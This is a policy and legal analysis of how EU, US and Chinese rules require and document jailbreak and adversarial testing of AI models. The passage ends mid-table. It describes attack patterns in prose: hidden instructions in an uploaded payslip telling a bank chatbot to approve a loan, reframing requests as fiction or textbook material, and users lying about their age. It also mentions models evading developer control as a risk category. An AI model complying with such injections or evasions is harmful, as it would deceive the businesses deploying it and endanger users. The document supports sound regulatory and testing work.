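The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These give the AI Office some idea of what the testers were doing, and may reveal a foolish set of requests or a careless grader. But five samples are far too few to check an attack success rate. If 1% of the attempts in a jailbreak test succeed, five random samples have a 95% chance of containing no successes, and the Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must then provide enough. Signatories must also include any particular exchange that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it isn't in the random sample, and this would surely cover a successful universal jailbreak for toxins.

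For each safeguard, the report describes how it meets the robustness requirement and what its limitations are. A signatory that knows its filter works less well in Welsh, or over long conversations, should therefore record this. Measure 7.2 also calls for a detailed justification of why the overall risk is acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. If a signatory had written, for example, that its justification would fail once a universal jailbreak was freely available, the AI Office could hold it to that statement when somebody published one.

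A model does not need the AI Office's approval before release. The Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not contain the detailed test results, so a model can be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the results of its jailbreak tests.

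Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. Measure 7.6's examples of such grounds include one of the foreseeable conditions coming true, a material change in the model's abilities, a near miss, and a development that casts serious doubt on earlier evaluations. The list does not mention new jailbreaks, but some would clearly be relevant. For example, the AI Security Institute's automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks could undermine a test in which people had searched by hand. A more direct provision requires a signatory to reassess its whole Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate, for example because mitigations have become materially less effective.

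The deadline for an update depends on what prompted it. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If someone else's discovery prompted the update, the signatory must finish both within "a reasonable amount of time" and then give the AI Office the confirmed update within five business days. For its most capable models, it must also supply an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

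Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a more detailed file for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can request it. The file must describe the safety mitigations and the evaluations, including their results and strategies. Signatories also keep track of their key decisions about risk. Measure 10.1 does not expressly require them to keep every prompt and answer, but a careful signatory would, because an investigator eight years later might be unable to repeat a test without the prompts.

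The public receives much less information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but a signatory could comply without publishing any attack success rates. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of successful attacks would show attackers how to repeat them. But a company could publish the number of attempts or the hours of testing without helping attackers.

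### Signatories and other providers

The Commission's list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with jailbreaks. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

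A provider that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55 for the Commission to assess, but the Act does not describe those means further. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A non-signatory such as Meta must still convince the Commission that its adversarial testing identifies and mitigates systemic risks, although it does not have to supply five random samples per evaluation or use the phrase "sufficiently robust". If the Commission disagrees, the company cannot point to an agreed text.

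A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies, but the Commission may still find that it has applied the Code badly, or that following it was not enough in a particular case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Act does require the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. The Code's main practical benefit to signatories is probably that they know in advance what the regulator will ask about.

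### Smaller models and their documentation

Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to conduct adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation that covers the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and to supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, but its entries on evaluation strategies and adversarial testing measures apply only to models with systemic risk. If the provider of a model without systemic risk has run jailbreak tests, the results belong in its documentation as part of the evaluation.

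Article 53 exempts providers from the documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, with published weights and information on architecture and use, unless the models present systemic risk. Such models are among the easiest to strip of their safeguards. The exemption makes some sense because outsiders can test a downloadable model themselves, but they may not do so.

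Providers of all other general-purpose models must also give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII sets out the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is for, its acceptable-use policy, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate it. Annex XII does not list jailbreak results. More broadly, the documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. A known weakness to jailbreaks is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, so a business customer has a reasonable argument for being told about it. The customer has a weaker argument for seeing the detailed test record, because Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The Model Report contains those details,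 but it goes to the AI Office and not to customers.

### Finished products

The Act's requirements for AI systems, the products that companies build around models, depend mostly on what the system is for. The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under *Article 15*, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 adds that they must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works.

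It is uncertain whether this covers jailbreaks. Prompt injection fits the wording easily, since a stranger who hides instructions in a document has no permission to influence the system. A person who jailbreaks a system, however, is often an authorised user, and so arguably not a "third party" at all. The better argument is that permission to use a system does not include permission to subvert it, and that the vulnerability is the same whoever exploits it. Paragraph 5 also requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes many jailbreaks regardless of who the attacker is.

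Article 15 does not expressly require red-teaming, but a provider would find it hard to show resilience without attacking the system. The provider's technical documentation must include the testing procedures, robustness metrics, and signed and dated test reports. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, but the same provision does not require them to include an attack success rate.

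The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the technical standards were late. It left the duties in Article 55 in force.

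The Omnibus also added a ban that is the closest thing in the Act to a legal minimum for resistance to jailbreaking. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps, whose makers intend this result. It also covers ordinary image generators if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

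To be adequate under Recital 12, the safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A user who gets a forbidden image by rewording the request, or by pretending it is for a medical textbook, has circumvented the safeguards without modifying anything. The provider probably does not have to prevent circumvention by somebody who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it. If a provider observes circumvention, or somebody reports it, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures.

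Unlike Article 55, this prohibition applies regardless of the model's size. It also concerns whether the safeguards work, while Article 55 requires testing and documentation. The word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence, and jailbreak tests are the natural source of it, though the recital prescribes no particular test. The maximum fine is higher than under Article 55, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Testing an image generator for child abuse material can itself produce illegal images, but under Recital 13 the prohibition should not prevent red-teaming and evaluation to check compliance, where national law recognises a "without right" defence.

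The recital does not specify how many successful attacks are too many. An image is certainly "reproducible" if it appears every time somebody uses a well-known prompt, and hardly so if it appears once in 100,000 attempts, but most of the cases that regulators will argue about fall between these extremes.

### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank in Ireland builds a customer-service chatbot on a model with systemic risk from a large American developer. The bank pays for access, writes its own instructions for the model and puts the chatbot on its website under its own name. The developer is the provider of the model, and the bank is the provider of the chatbot.

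The developer has a duty to test for the systemic risk that a customer will jailbreak the bank's chatbot and get help with a biological weapon. It cannot test that particular chatbot, which it may never have seen. However, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice, its evaluations must match the ways it expects companies to use the model, and a chatbot with a company's own instructions is one of the most predictable uses.

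If the customer instead talks the chatbot into promising a mortgage at 0.1%, there is no systemic risk, so the developer's duty under Article 55 does not cover it. The AI Act does not require the bank to test for this either, because a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and lost cards is not a high-risk system. The Act mainly requires the bank to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The bank still has strong commercial reasons to test the chatbot, and EU rules on data protection and on banks' digital resilience may require it to, particularly if the chatbot can look up accounts.

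But if the bank lets the chatbot assess loan applicants' creditworthiness, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system, and the bank, as its provider, must meet Article 15 from 2 December 2027. An applicant might attempt a prompt injection by uploading a payslip with hidden text that instructs the model to approve the loan, or a jailbreak by arguing with the chatbot until it ignores the bank's criteria. A bank that tested only for prompt injection, because Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", would be taking a considerable risk.

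The bank will need the developer's help with this. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the two to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the bank needs to comply fully with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the purpose is to let providers of high-risk systems that rely on other companies' components meet their obligations. CERRE took "components" in the original wording to include models, and the Omnibus removed any doubt by adding "AI model" to the list. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model has the same duty, because the exception for free and open-source components does not extend to such models. Article 25 doesn't specify that the agreement must cover jailbreak results, so the bank has to ask for them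 and show that it needs them.

The bank might instead have bought a finished chatbot from a software company and later used it on loan applications. This change of purpose makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, and the software company stops being the provider of that particular system. Under the amended Article 25, the software company must still cooperate, which includes, where relevant, telling the bank about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it targeted access for testing. A jailbreak that the company already knows about would seem to be a failure mode. But the company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to this information under that provision, so it should read the terms before repurposing the chatbot.

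Fine-tuning the developer's model on the bank's own records would not usually change any of this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a bank would use. The bank would still have to repeat its own tests, since fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

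By the end of 2027, then, the duties in the example would fall as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for systemic risks and document the results | Developer | August 2025 |
| Explain the model's capabilities and limitations to the bank | Developer | August 2025 |
| Make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI | Bank | August 2026 |
| Make the chatbot resilient to attack, if it assesses creditworthiness | Bank | December 2027 |
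| Agree in writing on information and technical access, for the same use | Bank and developer | December 2027 |

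## What do United States laws require?

No American statute has a provision like the one in Article 55. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models, but none of the three mentions jailbreaks, red-teaming or adversarial testing. Instead, they require each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, so whether a developer has a legal duty to attack its own safeguards depends largely on what it wrote in that framework. Congress has passed no comparable law, although several bills and drafts are circulating.

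### Three laws with almost the same text

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. The law firm thinks the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the developers they cover will operate in all three states.

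Older descriptions of the New York law are now misleading, because the 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, compares California's law with the text that New York's legislature passed in 2025. That text prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The prohibition might well have covered a model with dangerous knowledge and weak refusals.

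A few provisions of these laws can cover jailbreak testing. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer applies mitigations to catastrophic risks, how it reviews whether they are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The summaries that the developer publishes with each new model must also state how far outside evaluators were involved.

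The best argument that the laws already require some jailbreak testing is that refusal training and filters are mitigations in the ordinary sense of the word, and it is hard to see how anybody could review a filter's adequacy without trying to get past it. But the laws only require the developer to describe its approach and then follow that description. A developer could describe a review in which engineers read and discuss the design documents, and the laws set no standard that this review would fail.

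The wording differs slightly between states. In California and Illinois the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while in New York it describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A single sentence about evaluating safeguards would be harder to defend in New York, though no court has yet said how much detail is enough. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act may be able to clarify this, because the act contains a section on rulemaking.

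CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the California bill, shows that an earlier version would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures they use to assess catastrophic risks. The legislature struck those words. A developer accused of saying too little about its tests could cite the deletion as evidence that California chose not to demand more. The state's attorney general could answer that a framework must still explain how the developer reviews its mitigations, which is difficult to do without mentioning tests.

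The published summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk made under the framework and "other steps" taken to fulfil it. If the framework makes jailbreak testing part of the assessment, the results belong in the summary. If a developer runs the same tests but doesn't mention them in its framework, it can probably leave both favorable and unfavorable results out of the summary.

A developer must publish a new summary when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Suppose a developer loosens a biology filter because too many students have complained about refusals. The model is the same, but the service may now be much easier to jailbreak. The developer initially decides whether this is a substantial modification, and its framework must explain how it makes that decision. Giving an outside team access to an unreleased model for evaluation does not count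 as deploying it, so a developer can have its safeguards attacked early without having to publish anything first.

### Which jailbreaks count

The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, and that definition determines which jailbreaks matter under them. The harm must be on the scale described earlier, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

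A cyberattack may fall outside what these laws define as catastrophic, however much damage it does, if a human supervises the model throughout. This could exclude an attack on an electricity company by a criminal who jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step. The attack is much more likely to fall within the definition if the criminal names a target and leaves the model unsupervised. Developers test for both kinds of user, but a framework that covered only what these laws define as catastrophic could neglect users who direct the model step by step.

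The definition also leaves out information that the public can already find elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", unless the only other place to get it is another foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind these laws regulate). If a jailbroken model reproduces the properties of a nerve agent from a chemistry textbook, the jailbreak has worked but has not revealed a catastrophic risk. A test built on textbook questions could therefore produce a high attack success rate that has little bearing on these laws. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks applies a similar principle to publicly available information.

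However, a developer cannot excuse weak safeguards by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. Under the laws, a model's contribution counts even if other models would have given the same help.

The meaning of "substantially similar form" is less clear. The steps for making a toxin may be scattered over twenty papers, some of them wrong. If a model assembles the steps, corrects the errors and answers questions when the user's first batch fails, it has arguably supplied something that no published source contains. OpenAI's view that a weapon-maker would need repeated, tailored help supports this reading. Testers who want results that are useful under these laws should compare each answer with what a person could find with a search engine, and record the comparison.

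The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, as well as harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These two exclusions will matter less often.

### Two frameworks

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. Alder's framework contains this promise: "Before releasing such a model, we will have an outside team spend at least 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with all production filters on. We will not release the model until we have fixed any that they find." Birch's framework has one sentence on the subject: "We evaluate our safeguards and consider whether they are adequate before release."

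Both companies are in a hurry. Each hires the same outside team, stops the testing after 12 hours without a successful jailbreak, and releases its model.

Alder has violated SB 53 because it did not comply with its own framework. California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty even if nobody ever jailbreaks the model. In AGORA's copy of the act, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the rule against false and misleading statements, so it would not excuse the missing 28 hours. If Alder also claims in its system card that it tested the model in line with its framework, that claim is probably a further violation.

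Birch has done what it promised, although its model got the same test. Even if Birch had done no jailbreak testing, the attorney general would have to argue that evaluating a safeguard implies attacking it. The attorney general would do better to challenge the framework itself, which barely describes in one sentence how Birch reviews its mitigations and omits third parties. Failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation, and New York's requirement of detail would make the case stronger there.

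The rule against misleading statements also applies to Birch. If Birch claims in its system card that the safeguards "withstood months of expert attack", the 12-hour record would be damaging. A company might also state truthfully that its model resisted 3,000 jailbreak attempts, without mentioning that they were 30 methods reworded 100 times each. A regulator could reasonably call that misleading, because it suggests much stronger evidence than the company has. Whether it is materially misleading would depend on how much the company relied on the test to justify releasing the model.

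These laws give a cautious company a reason to write vaguely, as Birch does, because each specific promise is another one it can break. They do little to reward Alder for its candour. Companies do have some other reasons to be specific. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice need a more detailed Framework anyway, and publishing a vaguer one in California would look strange. Customers may also prefer a supplier that makes specific commitments.

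A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It would apparently have been lawful, then, for Alder to reduce the 40 hours in its framework to ten, release the model, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later. The public would at least have seen the change and could have asked why the company made it just before a launch.

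### Audit, publication and redaction

The main difference between the three laws is that only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework and publication duties. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

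The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, not whether its safeguards work, and the act doesn't require the auditor to enter any prompts into the company's model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with the companies' "own standards". In the example, an auditor with access to the time sheets would catch Alder's shortfall and, if it was material, would have to describe it, explain it and recommend improvements. The auditor might find that Birch had complied.

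| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Developers that need a framework | Large frontier developers | The same | The same |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
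| Published with a new model | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form |
| Published after an audit | Nothing | Nothing | A summary and the redacted report |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same |

California and New York both nearly required audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the legislature dropped audits, which were due to start in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, and that it raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. In New York, according to the NYU Stern Center, an audit requirement was removed after months of negotiation in which industry was heavily involved.

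The redaction rules suit jailbreak testing fairly well. A developer can remove the wording of an attack that still works, on grounds of public safety, and publish the number of attempts and the result. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. A company would have more difficulty removing an embarrassing attack success rate on that ground, since a percentage does not help an attacker much. It might call the figure a trade secret, or write a summary too general to include it.

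All three states require developers to keep the information they redact from published documents for five years, but this is not a general duty to keep test records. A company could delete the transcripts of a jailbreak test a month after release if they were never part of a document it had to publish. The Illinois audit gives large developers a practical reason to keep more, because they must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they published. They may require the auditor to read the materials on their premises and take no copies.

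The Illinois act gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access to a redacted version of the audit report, so they see less than the auditor does. To learn how Alder's outside team spent its 12 hours, they might need to open an investigation.

### Chatbots and children

California's SB 1119 (2026), a child-safety law for chatbots, requires its own risk assessments and audits. It covers a kind of harm that the frontier laws do not, because a chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself falls far short of those laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

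Children try to get around safeguards. A 13-year-old may claim to be 30, or ask for methods of self-harm as material for a story. An assessment that covered only straightforward questions from honest users would miss both, and would make the product seem safer for children than it is. A duty to assess risks to children can therefore sensibly be read to include foreseeable attempts like these. But it is looser than a duty to conduct adversarial testing, and an auditor who checks that an assessment exists may not ask how many evasions the company tried. A company would be wise to test the common ones and record the results even if nobody asks for them.

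### Federal orders and bills

The federal government once defined red-teaming. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It described teams that use adversarial methods to look for harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour and risks from misuse. This definition covers testing for jailbreaks, but it also covers much other testing, such as looking for discriminatory answers.

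President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies developing the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report to the government the results of red-team tests and what they had done to improve those results. It defined a model as dangerous by its abilities, even if safeguards kept users from reaching them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither the definition nor the reporting duty is in force. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a broader federal shift since 2023, from concern about safety to active opposition to state regulation of frontier AI.

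Members of Congress have since proposed several replacements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would apply most directly to jailbreaks. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a threshold of computing power would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before release. Government testers would have to use jailbreaking techniques at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. Developers that released a model without taking part would face daily fines.

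This is more demanding than anything in the state laws, because the attacker would work for the government and the standard would rise as attackers improved. It would also be hard to carry out, because the testers would need to know about methods that criminals have not yet published and keep up with every important release. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would use what it learned to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress, but the bill itself does not fix a level of resistance that a model must reach. The bill mainly concerns this federal programme and does not set out to replace the state laws.

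In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft adopted many of the states' safety provisions and added a voluntary federal testing programme. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the draft's successor, acknowledges that this override drew substantial criticism.

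The same two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework, as they do in California, and undergo an annual compliance audit, as they will in Illinois. More importantly, a new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The summary does not list those requirements, but they could include jailbreak testing, in which case Birch's single sentence would no longer be enough.

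The bill would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. This organisation would judge on a continuing basis whether the company's mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could hardly assess filters and refusals without attacking them, or at least examining the records of someone who had. This provision comes closer to requiring that safeguards work than any other American law or proposal that relies on a company's framework.

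Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to estimate those benefits, which a jailbreak test does not measure, and might accept weaker safeguards for a model that is very useful to medical researchers. Two honest verifiers with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether the mitigation is acceptable. The company would also choose and pay its verifier, which is presumably why the bill calls for an annual government report on whether these organisations are independent of the industry.

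The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. This would cover much of the AI-assisted hacking that the state definitions leave out when a human supervises the model. Developers would have a clearer legal reason to test for cyber jailbreaks than they have in California.

In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws this clause targets. The bill would preserve state laws protecting minors, so SB 1119 has a good chance of surviving. It would also preserve generally applicable laws and state rules on how companies and people use AI.

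A third group in the House wants to keep the state laws. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks on the companies' work, and emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could demand stricter tests. The sponsors were still taking comments on the text, and the announcement does not specify what outside checks of a safeguard would have to involve.

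### Disclosure or prescribed tests?

The dispute underlying these proposals is whether the law should prescribe how developers test their safeguards or require them to disclose what they have chosen to do. California deliberately chose disclosure. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the bill a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

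Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment written with twelve others, gives the fullest defence of this choice. AI changes so fast that a government which acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions, and has them disclose the evidence for those precautions so that public bodies can check it. Later laws can then build on what the state has learned. (One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, and another the California office that receives developers' reports.)

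The history of jailbreak testing partly supports this argument, because fixed tests go out of date. If California had written the best tests of 2024 into a statute, companies might now be passing them with models that a competent attacker could break in an afternoon. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also raise cost. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and sparing smaller companies. This point is fair for start-ups but weaker for developers that spend billions on training and could easily afford a few weeks of expert attacks.

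Critics think disclosure leaves too much to the companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The signatories included FAR.AI, which had found large differences in the cost of jailbreaking leading models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a separate proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for red-teaming before any release and "adequate safeguards" wherever the tests reveal dangerous capabilities.

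The critics could point to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which did not trigger California's disclosure rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company then asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The incident was not a jailbreak, but it shows that a disclosure law can miss an event that nearly everyone would want disclosed.

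FAR.AI's comparison is more relevant to safeguards, since SB 53 was already in force when the group found those differences. Publishing frameworks had evidently not brought the weaker developers up to the level of the stronger ones, although the law was new and may still have that effect. Nobody could have identified the gap from the summaries the law requires, because they need not include the number of attempts, the filters in use or the rule for judging success.

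Prescribing safeguards by law is also difficult, and the critics have not solved the problem. "Adequate safeguards" is no more precise than the EU's "sufficiently robust", so a regulator would still have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaking to require. Setting the level too low would give companies official approval for weak protection, and setting it too high would keep useful models off the market or make them refuse too many harmless requests.

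A law could avoid much of this by letting developers choose and update their attack methods but requiring them to publish the number of attempts, the testers' time and skill, the configuration and the result. *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set minimum contents. Such requirements would add almost no work for a developer like Alder, which would already have the figures, and would make it much harder for Birch to disclose so little.

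## What do other countries require?

China sets numerical pass marks for testing generative AI, which European and American laws do not. Under *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Companies run these tests before they launch a service to the public, and officials then test the model themselves. However, the standard does not require any of the test questions to be jailbreak attempts. South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore set no comparable pass marks.

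### Who files what in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore run a powerful model in-house without any assessment under the measures, whereas California requires large developers to review their safeguards before extensive internal use.

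Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase generally covers any chatbot or image generator open to the public, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies make two filings, one for their algorithms with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and one for their generative AI services with its provincial office. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise regarded the algorithm filing as largely a formality. The generative AI filing was much harder and could involve several rounds of testing and retraining.

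The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps of this second filing. The company gets a form from the provincial office, carries out its own assessment and submits the report, along with its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the national CAC, which does its own review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the provincial stage corrects its documents or adjusts its model and tries again.

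The company must supply two kinds of test account, one with its moderation filters on and one with them off. Officials can then see whether the model failed to refuse a dangerous request or a filter failed to block the answer, and they don't have to guess which configuration the company tested. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does not spell out such a requirement.

A company that builds an application on another developer's filed model follows a lighter procedure. It registers the application and does not have to submit a safety assessment report, although the Guangzhou government still asks for test accounts. The company's instructions to the model may make it easier to jailbreak, and the original developer's report would not show this.

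By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* gives totals of 988 and 598 by 30 June. The 192 additional filings in four months are a lot for officials to test thoroughly, and one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up.

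Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has described companies as merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan has argued that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the Guangzhou procedure better, because a company can't launch without the number and the CAC can keep asking for changes. Since the CAC publishes only successful filings, outsiders can't tell how often its tests lead companies to strengthen their safeguards.

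### The question banks

SAMR issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk with its application. CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

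The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. An answer "qualifies" if it contains none of these risks.

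A company writes three banks of questions. The first is used to check what the model generates and must cover all 31 risks. The second contains questions the model should refuse and covers at least the 17 risks in the first two groups. The third contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. Each bank must cover every language and type of content the service offers, and the company must update it at least once a month.

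| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers qualify |
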